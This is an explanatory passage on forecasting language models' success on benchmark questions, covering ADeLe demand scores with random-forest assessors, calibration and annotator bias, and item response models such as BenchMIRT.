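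A few odd questions can change a single tree a lot, so the program grows each tree from a different random sample of the training questions and averages the trees' forecasts. A forest can also learn that two demands together reduce the chance of success more than their separate effects would suggest. Logistic regression gives every score a fixed weight, so it can't learn this unless someone adds the combinations by hand. On familiar questions, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.839 for the forest.

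Zhou and colleagues compared the forest with two assessors that use the question's text instead of its demand scores. One is another random forest, which receives the average of the question's word embeddings. These come from GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Averaging discards word order, so "Ana is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Ana" give this assessor the same input. The other is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the full text.

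For each of the 15 models, training took 4 seconds with the demand scores and 160 seconds with the embeddings, both on a laptop processor. Fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

The 4 seconds don't include scoring the questions. Scoring the battery took almost 290,000 responses from GPT-4o, though the same scores can be reused for every model. Each new question needs 18 more responses before the forest can make a forecast. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each response, or 18,000 per question. The models that answered the questions were limited to 2,000 tokens, or 16,384 if they were trained to reason at length. So a forecast for one model on one question could easily use more tokens than the answer.

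*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by an ADeLe co-author, argues that scoring is usually much cheaper than running the benchmarks, because the annotator doesn't have to solve the tasks. This seems more plausible for long jobs, such as building a web page, than for most of ADeLe's questions.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For familiar items, the researchers divided the questions into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted results on the tenth, repeating this until every question had a prediction. For the other two tests, they left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC (higher is better), then the ECE (lower is better).

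| Test | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

These averages cover the 15 models in the 2025 preprint and are weighted by each model's success rate, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002. The figures barely changed on publication. In a chart the ADeLe Team released in 2026, every model's AUROC on familiar items and on new tasks is within 0.006 of the preprint's. For new benchmarks, the supplement to the *Nature* paper reports similar averages for two variants of the forest, 0.745 with the scales merged into broader ones and 0.735 with one forest trained on all 15 models.

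On familiar items, the demand scores rank questions no better than fine-tuned Llama, which was slightly ahead for ten of the 15 models. The forest had the higher AUROC for 13 models on new tasks and for all 15 on new benchmarks. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls the gain in AUROC on new tasks marginal and puts more weight on calibration, where the forest's error is less than a third of Llama's.

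Llama's forecasts seem too extreme. Calibration plots in the supplement show that, for GPT-4o on familiar items, Llama gave 61% of the questions a forecast below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 38% for the forest. The two ranked the questions about equally well and the forest was almost perfectly calibrated, so many of Llama's extreme forecasts were probably overconfident.

Researchers can often correct overconfidence easily by adjusting the forecasts to match results on a separate set of graded questions. Zhou and colleagues don't describe doing this for Llama, so the adjustment may remove part of the forest's advantage on familiar items. The forest's better calibration matters more on a new benchmark, where there are no graded questions to use for the adjustment.

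The AUROC for word embeddings is 0.480, which is worse than chance, and for GPT-4o alone it is 0.398. An assessor that has learned nothing useful can score below 0.5 if the researchers pool the forecasts from all the left-out benchmarks before calculating the AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 30% on another of equal size. An assessor that always forecasts the average success rate in its training data will forecast 0.30 for the first benchmark and 0.90 for the second, because each time it was trained only on the other one. Its AUROC over both is 0.19. With 20 benchmarks the effect is much weaker, but a useless assessor still scores below 0.5.

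Pooling would also make the forecasts look better calibrated than they are on individual benchmarks. If the forecast is 0.70 on two equally large new benchmarks and the model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, the errors cancel and the pooled ECE is zero. Zhou and colleagues almost certainly pooled the forecasts, because some of the benchmarks have only about 30 questions and chance alone would give each of those a large ECE. The 0.037 for new benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about calibration on any one of them, and someone with a single new use for a model needs to know how well calibrated the forecasts are for that use.

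### Why the forecasts for o1 get worse

The averages conceal a large difference between GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, and o1.

| Model and assessor | Familiar items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, demand scores | 0.882 / 0.014 | 0.852 / 0.023 | 0.826 / 0.058 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned Llama | 0.879 / 0.039 | 0.831 / 0.067 | 0.740 / 0.136 |
| o1, demand scores | 0.853 / 0.011 | 0.811 / 0.033 | 0.710 / 0.015 |
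| o1, fine-tuned Llama | 0.848 / 0.031 | 0.761 / 0.101 | 0.704 / 0.095 |

On new benchmarks, the demand scores still separate GPT-4o's successes from its failures fairly well, and much better than Llama does. For o1, the AUROC falls to 0.710, only 0.006 above Llama's. The forecasts for o1 remain well calibrated overall, so they would give a reasonable estimate of the total number of errors across the new benchmarks, but they don't predict well which questions o1 will get wrong.

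Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why forecasts get worse on new benchmarks. First, the benchmarks make different combinations of demands, and those of ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks, hardly overlap with the others'. The forest therefore has few similar questions to learn from when such a benchmark is new. Second, the battery has too few questions that are hard for the strongest models. Even at level 5 the best models succeed fairly often, so the scores can't identify a group of questions that o1 nearly always gets wrong. o1 made only about 2,500 errors in the whole battery.

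The shortage of hard questions can't be the whole explanation. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters got 44.5% of the questions wrong, which leaves plenty of failures to learn from, yet its AUROC falls from 0.790 on new tasks to 0.676 on new benchmarks. Llama 3.2 11B, which got 53.7% wrong, only falls from 0.799 to 0.786. All six models trained to reason at length lose between 0.05 and 0.12 between the two tests, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other nine.

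These six models share a kind of training that improves logical and quantitative reasoning more than knowledge, so their remaining errors may depend less on how demanding a question is overall and more on its field. An assessor trained without chemistry questions couldn't predict that a model good at hard mathematics would be bad at naming molecules. This is only a guess, and checking it would require separate results for each left-out benchmark.

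Randomness in the answers is a less likely cause. The researchers ran the six reasoning models with settings that make answers vary from run to run, and the other nine with settings that minimise this. But randomness would also lower the AUROC on familiar items, where o1 and GPT-4o differ by only 0.03.

Zhou and colleagues expect forecasts for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar items once the training questions cover the possible combinations of demands well enough. That is plausible if the 19 scores capture most of what makes a question hard. Adding training questions will help less if models also fail for reasons the scores leave out.

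### A formula that needs no training

Because a random forest with many trees is hard to inspect, the supplement also tests a formula that predicts success directly from a model's ability profile and a question's demand profile. The formula doesn't require training an assessor, but the model still has to be run on the battery to measure its abilities.

For each scale, the formula takes the gap between ability and demand and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, x = σ(ability − demand). It then combines the n probabilities by a *generalised mean*:

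S = [(x₁^r + … + xₙ^r)/n]^(1/r)

The number r sets how much the lowest values count. With r = 1, S is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the values' product. As r becomes very negative, S approaches the smallest value, so the demand the model meets least well determines the forecast.

The toy system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 shows what is at stake. Leaving guessing aside, its chances on the item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 are:

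| Scale | Ability | Demand | Gap | σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The smallest value is 0.12, the geometric mean is 0.52 and the arithmetic mean is 0.67. The same abilities and demands can therefore give a forecast of almost certain failure or of probable success, depending on the rule for combining them. Zhou and colleagues' own forecast of failure is right if the lowest value decides. But the supplement reports results only for r = 0, 0.25 and 1, and all three of these make success more likely than not. (With r = 0.25 the forecast is 0.57.)

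The problem grows with the number of scales. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of success on each of 17 of ADeLe's scales and 0.12 on the last. The geometric mean is 0.85 and the arithmetic mean is 0.90, so one badly unmet demand has little effect on either. On a specialist medical question, which requires no spatial reasoning or mind modelling, every ability the question doesn't need raises the model's predicted chance of success.

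This hurts calibration more than ranking, because a question with one unmet demand still gets a lower forecast than an otherwise identical question with none. The formula's average scores fit this pattern:

| Combining rule | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (geometric mean) | 0.738 | 0.206 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.757 | 0.106 |
| r = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.741 | 0.137 |

The formula does best at r = 0.25, with an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.734 for o1. Its average of 0.757 is slightly above the forest's 0.747 on new benchmarks, but the comparison favours the formula. The model abilities it uses are measured on the whole battery, including the questions it then predicts, and 0.25 is the best of three settings tried on those same questions. The advantage is probably small, because eighteen abilities per model are too few to encode many answers. A fair test would measure the abilities without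 the new benchmark.

The choice of demand scales affects how well the formula predicts success. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to scores based on Bloom's taxonomy, where the best average AUROC was 0.700, and to scores for six kinds of task, such as summarising and retrieving information, where the best was 0.671.

The way the formula handles guessing may explain some of its poor calibration. The full version includes the chance of a correct guess as a nineteenth value in the mean. For an open-ended question, that chance is 0. With r = 0 the mean is geometric, so a single zero makes the whole mean zero. Unless the researchers' program replaces the zero with a small positive number, the formula then predicts certain failure on every open-ended question, however easy. With r = 0.25, the zero lowers the forecast by about a fifth. The chance of a correct guess should raise the forecast when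 ability falls short, as c does in the three-parameter model, but averaging it in like another ability doesn't do that.

The formula is useful for explaining a forecast and for ranking questions, but its typical error on the battery is about 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the forest on familiar items.

### The claim of 88% accuracy

Public summaries have overstated the results. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, which introduced the preprint, says that the system "achieved approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. A later Microsoft summary by the ADeLe Team repeats the figure and applies it to new tasks.

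The figure is almost certainly GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar items. On new tasks, the AUROC is 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-405B. On new benchmarks, it is 0.83 and 0.82, respectively.

AUROC only compares the forecasts for successes with those for failures, so an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are correct. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, counting a forecast above 50% as "yes". It depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Always predicting success would be right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for o1, but the AUROC would be only 0.5 for both.

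The calibration plots allow a rough estimate of the forest's accuracy on familiar items, because they show how many questions received a forecast in each tenth of the range. For GPT-4o, 5,615 questions had forecasts above 0.9, and because the forest is well calibrated, about 95% of those "yes" predictions should be right. Combining this with the same estimate for the other nine groups gives an overall accuracy of about 83%.

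For o1 the same calculation gives about 86%, although the AUROC is lower than for GPT-4o. That is only about two points better than always predicting success. If a model rarely fails, even a good assessor will seldom put the chance of failure above 50%. The assessor is useful because it distinguishes questions with a 30% risk of failure from those with a 3% risk, and accuracy doesn't reflect that difference.

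*New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) avoids the error by giving no percentage. However, it calls the predictions for new tasks accurate without mentioning that they get worse on unfamiliar material.

### Newer models

None of the 15 models is close to the frontier in late 2026, and Zhou and colleagues ran the strongest, o1, at its lowest reasoning setting. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint.

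Work extending ADeLe to later models has focused on ability profiles. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers 21 models but none of Anthropic's Claude models. On every group of scales, at least one model now has an ability above 5. The analysis relies on the original experiment for evidence that the scores predict success, so it doesn't show whether they do so for the newer models.

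Predictions for today's models may well be worse, at least with the present questions. A model that answers 97% of the battery correctly gives an assessor fewer than 500 failures to learn from, about a fifth as many as o1 does. Some of those failures will come from wrong official answers or grading mistakes, which no demand score could predict. The forest's AUROC for o1 on new benchmarks is already the weakest part of the evidence, and o1 resembles today's models more than GPT-4o does.

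The co-author who wrote *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* expects harder questions to increase the forest's lead over fine-tuned language models. When only accuracy matters, the same post suggests fine-tuning a strong language model on both the text and the demand scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also uses the demand scores to train assessors that estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

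A replication could reuse the existing rubrics and scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites researchers to send in other models' results on each question, and training a forest on those results takes seconds. The most informative test would repeat the new-benchmark comparison on several current reasoning models and report each left-out benchmark separately.

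## Which features carry the prediction, and what limits it

The forest that predicts success from ADeLe's scores receives 19 numbers for each question. Sixteen describe abilities or knowledge, and the other three are the extraneous features (atypicality, volume and unguessability). If the forest's predictions depended mostly on those three, their accuracy would be weak evidence that the ability and knowledge scales matter. Zhou and colleagues checked this by retraining the forest on subsets of the features. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models. The figures for the full set come from the published version and differ from the preprint's by at most 0.001.

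| Features given to the forest | Familiar items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All but the three extraneous features | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The best six | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| The three extraneous features alone | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Dropping the extraneous features lowers predictive performance by 0.011 to 0.016, while dropping the 16 ability and knowledge scores lowers it by about 0.10. The scores therefore contribute much more information that the other group lacks. But the extraneous features alone predict far better than chance, so the two groups must contain much of the same information.

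Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' familiar questions, bundled steps and guessable formats. That is probably part of the explanation, but atypicality and volume also tend to rise with the cognitive demands in this battery. A long, unusual problem usually requires hard reasoning too, so a random forest given only its length can still predict a likely failure. The number of answer options may also reveal which benchmark a question comes from, which doesn't help on a new benchmark. The three features do lose more of their lead over chance there, 40% compared with 27% for the full set. For o1, their AUROC on new benchmarks is only 0.598.

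The researchers ranked the features by shuffling each feature's values in turn among the questions and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. The six that mattered most were knowing what one knows, unguessability, formal sciences, learning and abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. On new benchmarks, forecasts using these six are almost as good as those using all 19, and for o1 they are better (0.737 versus 0.710).

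A forest with more features can pick up more patterns that hold only in its training benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this is why adding features in order of importance stopped helping on unfamiliar material after about eight. The six features also had an unfair advantage, because their ranking drew on results from the whole battery, including the benchmarks that the test treated as new. Forecasts from these six were less well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.056 instead of 0.038.

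### One rating instead of 19 scores

A simpler rival is to ask GPT-4o how difficult each question is, from 1 to 5, and train the forest on that single number. Zhou and colleagues tried this with and without a rubric. They also gave the forest the Bloom levels and the six kinds of task that they had tried with the training-free formula. (Two captions in the supplement have new tasks and new benchmarks the wrong way round. The columns below follow the ADeLe figures that those captions quote for comparison.)

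| Features given to the forest | Familiar items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating, no rubric | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Difficulty rating, with rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom level and difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Kind of task | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Kind of task and difficulty rating | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
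| All 19 ADeLe features | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

On familiar items and new tasks, the full set beats the single rating by about 0.11, which fits the supplement's description of ADeLe's lead over all these rivals as large. On new benchmarks the gap shrinks to 0.048, and the single rating achieves about four-fifths of the full set's lead over chance. The full set is still clearly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038 compared with 0.090.

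The remaining lead on new benchmarks comes mostly from models without special training to reason at length. For these nine models, the 19 features beat the single rating by 0.04 to 0.14. For GPT-4o, the features score 0.826 and the single rating scores 0.733. For the six reasoning models, the lead is never more than 0.05, and the single rating is slightly better for two of them, the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Today's strongest models also reason at length, so detailed demand profiles may not predict their results on new material much better than a rough judgment of difficulty does.

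The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to combine the 1-to-5 rating with the number of answer options. None of the combinations in the supplement does this. The rating alone allows only five different forecasts, so many successes and failures are tied. Adding the number of options, which a program can count, would break many of these ties and supply one of the forest's most useful features.

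The rubric, which has GPT-4o rate the total expertise and mental effort that a question requires, made the rating worse. Without it, GPT-4o uses its own standards, which may be closer to what is hard for language models. Language models' direct ratings were poor predictors of difficulty for students in the studies of exam questions, but here they are used to predict the success of other language models.

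### Overlapping scales and hidden causes

Many of ADeLe's scales rise and fall together. The learning and abstraction scale has correlations above 0.8 with two others, and it is closely related to logical reasoning and to the three scales for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Prunty and colleagues therefore merged similar scales.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations come from the mix of questions in the battery, not from overlap between the concepts. Two scales are distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. For example, the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to work out where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may be level 4 for mind modelling but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

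Different features matter for different families of models. Logical reasoning is the second most important feature for the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it isn't among the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge of the natural sciences is fourth for the distilled models but isn't in the top ten for the other two families. This fits the idea that reasoning models' remaining errors depend more on the field of a question. However, merging all five knowledge scales into one, as the set of 11 broader scales does, slightly improved the forecasts on new benchmarks for five of the six reasoning models.

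The overlap barely reduces accuracy as long as new questions combine demands in the same way as the old ones. Suppose that in the training data, logical reasoning and abstraction always have the same level, and a model usually fails at level 4. The forest can predict this equally well from either score. If a new question requires level 4 for logic but only level 1 for abstraction, the forecast depends on which score the trees happened to use. It would be just as arbitrary to explain the model's failures by one scale rather than the other.

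A feature can predict failure without causing it, even if it doesn't overlap with other features. Knowing what one knows is the most important feature overall, but this doesn't show that models fail because they misjudge the limits of their knowledge. Zhou and colleagues link its importance, and that of unguessability, to the many multiple-choice questions in the benchmarks. One such question asks about the force on a ball rolling around the inside of a cone, and some of its ten options mean the same thing. For knowing what one knows, the human consensus was 2, but GPT-4o rated the question 4 and then got it wrong. The higher rating may reflect the confusing options as much as any need for self-knowledge.

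The preprint describes ADeLe's explanations as causal. Showing that would require questions that differ in one demand and match in the rest, like Embretson's matrix puzzles. Zhou and colleagues come closest when they analyze each scale using the questions selected for that scale in the ability profiles. On these questions, success falls as the demand level rises for every scale except spatial reasoning, and the correlation exceeds 0.25 in magnitude for 14 scales. They attribute the exception to a lack of suitable questions. But with this selection, other demands can still rise along with the one under study.

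The levels also may not measure what the rubrics are meant to capture. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes tying them to human results. It starts with items that people have already attempted, scores their demands with ADeLe, and uses a language model to estimate the share p of the world's population that would succeed. The item's level is −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, an item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2. This would give the levels a firmer meaning than an annotator's comparison with examples, although extrapolating from the people tested to the whole world again relies on a language model. It still wouldn't show which demand makes a model fail.

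### Whether the annotator scores its own failures as hard

GPT-4o scored the questions, and it is also one of the 15 models whose success the forest predicts. If it gives questions high scores because it can't solve them, the scores partly reflect which questions it gets wrong, and its success would seem easier to predict from the questions' demands than it really is. This suspicion is reasonable because GPT-4o is the most predictable of the 15 models.

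Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with scores from two other annotators.

| Annotator | All models: familiar items | All models: new benchmarks | GPT-4o: familiar items | GPT-4o: new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.747 | 0.882 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.739 | 0.876 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.714 | 0.847 | 0.788 |

If GPT-4o's scores revealed its own failures, changing the annotator should worsen the forecasts for GPT-4o much more than those for other models. On familiar items, switching to DeepSeek-V3 worsens the forecasts by 0.006 for GPT-4o and by 0.003 on average. On new benchmarks, the drop is 0.024 for GPT-4o and 0.008 on average, but it is even larger for o1 (0.037).

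The small Llama annotator allows a similar check. It presumably can't solve many of the harder questions, so its scores should be especially good at predicting the failures of its close relatives. Compared with GPT-4o's scores, however, they lower the AUROC on familiar items by 0.039 for Llama 3.2 11B, slightly more than the average drop of 0.035. The general loss probably occurs because a weak model misinterprets some of what it scores. Hwang and colleagues suspected the same of small models such as Mistral 7B in their study of reading questions.

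This is good evidence against a large bias peculiar to GPT-4o, but all three annotators are language models and may share a bias. If the same kinds of question are hard for all three, their scores could partly reflect what is hard for language models instead of what the rubrics describe. Such scores would help someone who only wants a forecast but mislead someone who wants to know why a model failed. Scores from people would settle this, but the human annotators scored only 50 questions per scale.

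Those 50 questions allow a rough test of whether GPT-4o's failures are related to its disagreements with people. The rank correlation averages −0.06 over the 18 scales, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that there is little or no association. But the values range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. Five of the 18 are beyond ±0.28, whereas chance alone would put only about one scale in 20 there with 50 questions. Because positive and negative values cancel, the average can't rule out a bias on particular scales.

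Whenever GPT-4o's score for a question's highest demand differed from the human consensus by two or more levels, GPT-4o's was higher. It answered some of these questions correctly, including one about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980 and 1981, and failed others, including one about heating sulfur dioxide. According to the supplement's commentary, GPT-4o scored the solved questions as easier than people did, but the accompanying examples show that it scored them as harder. On the failed questions, GPT-4o's scores predicted the outcome better than the human scores did, as one would expect if they reflected its own difficulties. There are too few examples to show how common this is.

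The test with shuffled answer options doesn't rule out bias, because a biased annotator can still give the same score every time. It did show that some scales are less stable than others, since agreement between GPT-4o's scores before and after shuffling was at least 0.85 on 17 scales but only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

ADeLe's developers ran all of these checks themselves. In the most useful outside test, people who had no part in writing the rubrics would score a few hundred questions on all 18 scales. Researchers could then train one random forest on the human scores and another on GPT-4o's scores for the same questions, and compare their forecasts.

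### What no feature can predict

Even perfect features would not give an AUROC of 1. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 50, and a forecaster knows these chances exactly. The typical result is:

| True chance of success | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |

Pairing each of the 70 successes with each of the 30 failures gives 2,100 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and the lower forecast in 25 × 5 = 125. The remaining 850 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or about 0.74. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and nobody could improve on them because nothing about the harder questions determines which 25 the model will get right.

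The highest achievable AUROC depends on how much the model's true chance of success varies between questions. If every question had the same chance of success, even a forecaster who knew the exact chances would have an AUROC of 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the features are poor, or that the model's success on these questions is largely a matter of luck.

Multiple-choice tests make a model's results harder to predict because some guesses are correct by luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with four options each. A forecaster who knows exactly which questions the model will guess on still can't tell which guesses will succeed, and gets an AUROC of 0.90. With ten options, it would be 0.95. Unguessability measures how likely a lucky guess is, but it doesn't help the forecaster tell which guesses will be lucky.

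Variation between runs also makes results less predictable. Zhou and colleagues note that it affects many models besides reasoning models, even at the setting meant to prevent it. Small changes of wording have a similar effect. Two phrasings of a question will usually receive the same demand scores, and a forest that uses only those scores will then give both the same forecast, even if the model answers one correctly and fails the other. An assessor that reads the text could in principle avoid this limit by learning which phrasings cause errors. Zhou and colleagues also list memorised questions among the irreducible sources of error, but someone with access to a model's training data could look for them.

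Grading errors matter most for strong models. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen grades and found that 98 were correct. If 2% of all grades are wrong, even a forecaster that knows exactly which questions a model truly answers correctly will have an AUROC below 1. For a model that is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, about 14 of the 308 recorded failures would be grading mistakes, and the forecaster's AUROC would be 0.97. For a model that is right on 970, about 19 of the 49 recorded failures would be mistakes, and the AUROC would fall to 0.80.

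Zhou and colleagues argue that errors in grading and annotation make their forecasts look worse than they are, and that both kinds of error will shrink as language models improve. Annotation seems to improve with better models, since GPT-4o's annotations gave better forecasts than the small Llama model's. Grading errors would have to fall quickly just to stop their effect from growing, because the same error rate distorts the results more as the models being tested make fewer real mistakes.

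Luck and grading errors don't explain the drop on new benchmarks, because the tests on familiar items and on new benchmarks use the same questions and recorded answers, so both have the same ceiling. The forest reached 0.838 on familiar items, so that ceiling must be at least about 0.838. Better features or more varied training questions could recover the 0.09 that the forest loses on new benchmarks. Finding out how far the ceiling is above 0.838 would require asking each model the same questions many times.

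## Item response models fitted to many language models

ADeLe's forecasts can use only the question properties that its rubrics cover. Researchers can instead fit an item response model, which needs no named properties. They collect right and wrong answers from many language models on the same questions, then use them to estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

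A measurement textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab calls the table of answers a *response matrix*. It has a row for each model and a column for each item. In this invented example, 1 means right, 0 means wrong, and a dash means nobody ran the model on the item.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1.29 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
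| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | −1.29 |
| **Difficulty** | −1.29 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 | none | |

The abilities and difficulties come from the Rasch model. Neither can be calculated without the other, so software alternates between estimating one and the other, a procedure that Takayama and Shimizu (2026) describe in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Suppose it starts with every difficulty at zero. Model A got three of four items right, so its ability is ln(3/1) = 1.10, and D's is −1.10. Holding the abilities fixed, the software then finds the difficulty of item 1 at which the four models' chances of solving it add up to 3, the number of models that solved it. That difficulty is −1.24. With the new difficulties, A's ability rises to 1.28, and after a few more rounds the values settle at those in the table.

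Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the forecasts unchanged, so the software also has to fix the zero of the scale, here by setting the average difficulty to zero.

The difficulty of item 5 can't be estimated because its column is empty, so any value fits equally well. An item that every model solved has no finite best estimate either, because the fit keeps improving as its difficulty falls towards minus infinity.

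An item response model can be fitted when a few answers are missing, and can then predict them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, after hiding a fifth of the answers. The average AUROC on the hidden answers was 0.83 with one ability per model and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. This is an easier test than any of ADeLe's, because other models had answered the same questions. Much of the predictive power came from the estimates of question difficulty rather than model ability.

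The precision of the difficulty estimates depends on the number of models. Even if the abilities in the invented table were known exactly, the standard error of item 2's difficulty would be about 1.1. With 100 models whose abilities were spread out in the same way, it would be 0.22. That figure is optimistic because it treats the models as independent, and many language models are variants of one another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected its 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Running one model many times doesn't help, since it adds no new subjects.

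The usual software also assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, but *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that those of language models may be skewed or clustered. Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) as evidence that non-normal abilities and the shortage of language models make the estimates less reliable. The shortage probably also explains why Truong and colleagues got no better forecasts from two-parameter and three-parameter item response models, which estimate more parameters for each item.

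### BenchMIRT

A model with one ability per subject can't represent a language model that reasons well but is easily talked into harmful requests. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each subject several abilities and each item a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the usual form is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where d sets how hard the item is overall. The table applies the formula to three invented items with d = 0. Model X has a safety ability of 1 and a reasoning ability of −1, and model Y has the reverse.

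| Item | Safety weight | Reasoning weight | X's chance | Y's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a disguised harmful request | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Avoiding a stereotype in a confusing story | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Not supplying dangerous knowledge | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The last item has a negative weight because it counts ignorance as success, so a better reasoner does worse.

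The main recent example of this approach is *BenchMIRT*, which the American research institute Ai2 released in September 2026. It uses the results of 100 language models, none newer than March 2025, on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten belong to a safety suite. The software wasn't given these categories, but it found two main dimensions. Ai2 named them safety and general reasoning after seeing which benchmarks were associated with each, and got the same two when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

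Most benchmarks measured what they were designed to measure. The exceptions resemble the last two invented items. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were related mainly to reasoning. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model that loses track of who did what can fail it without being prejudiced. Scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, were also related mainly to reasoning, but negatively. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was mixed. Its requests for phishing emails and similar help were related to safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less so.

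BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for forecasts based on the benchmark average. The second dimension may not account for all of this nine-point gain, since an item response model with one ability per language model and one difficulty per item would presumably recover part of it. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models by their results on held-out items.

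The names of the dimensions are less well supported than the model's predictions. Reversing the sign of every safety ability and every safety weight changes no prediction, and in one of Ai2's charts a lower score means a safer model. More generally, the two axes and the weights can be rotated together without changing the predictions, so the data don't determine which direction represents safety. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that dimensions found this way are a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis the data could reject, and instead fixes in advance which items belong to which dimension.

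The number of dimensions also depends on the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) found three factors in eight safety benchmarks given to 192 models, while BenchMIRT has a single dimension for safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few even for HarmBench alone, but the fit did not show what the others represented. The number and meaning of the dimensions matter a great deal for claiming that a model failed because it was unsafe, but not much for forecasting the results of more models of the same kind.

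### A map of models and items

In the Rasch and two-parameter models, a subject with a higher ability has a higher chance of success on every item. Luo and colleagues relaxed this by giving each model and each item a position on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of success are then

θ − b − (distance between the model and the item)

Suppose an item has b = −1. A model with an ability of 1 that lies 3 units from it has a 27% chance of solving it, while a weaker model with an ability of 0.5 that lies 0.5 units from it has a 73% chance. The stronger model can have the higher chance on an item elsewhere on the map.

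The map covers 1,348 models from a public leaderboard and the 5,761 BBH items. Within many tasks, it grouped items by their correct answer rather than by the kind of reasoning they require. In a task about following directions, the 145 items whose answer is "No" form one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" form another.

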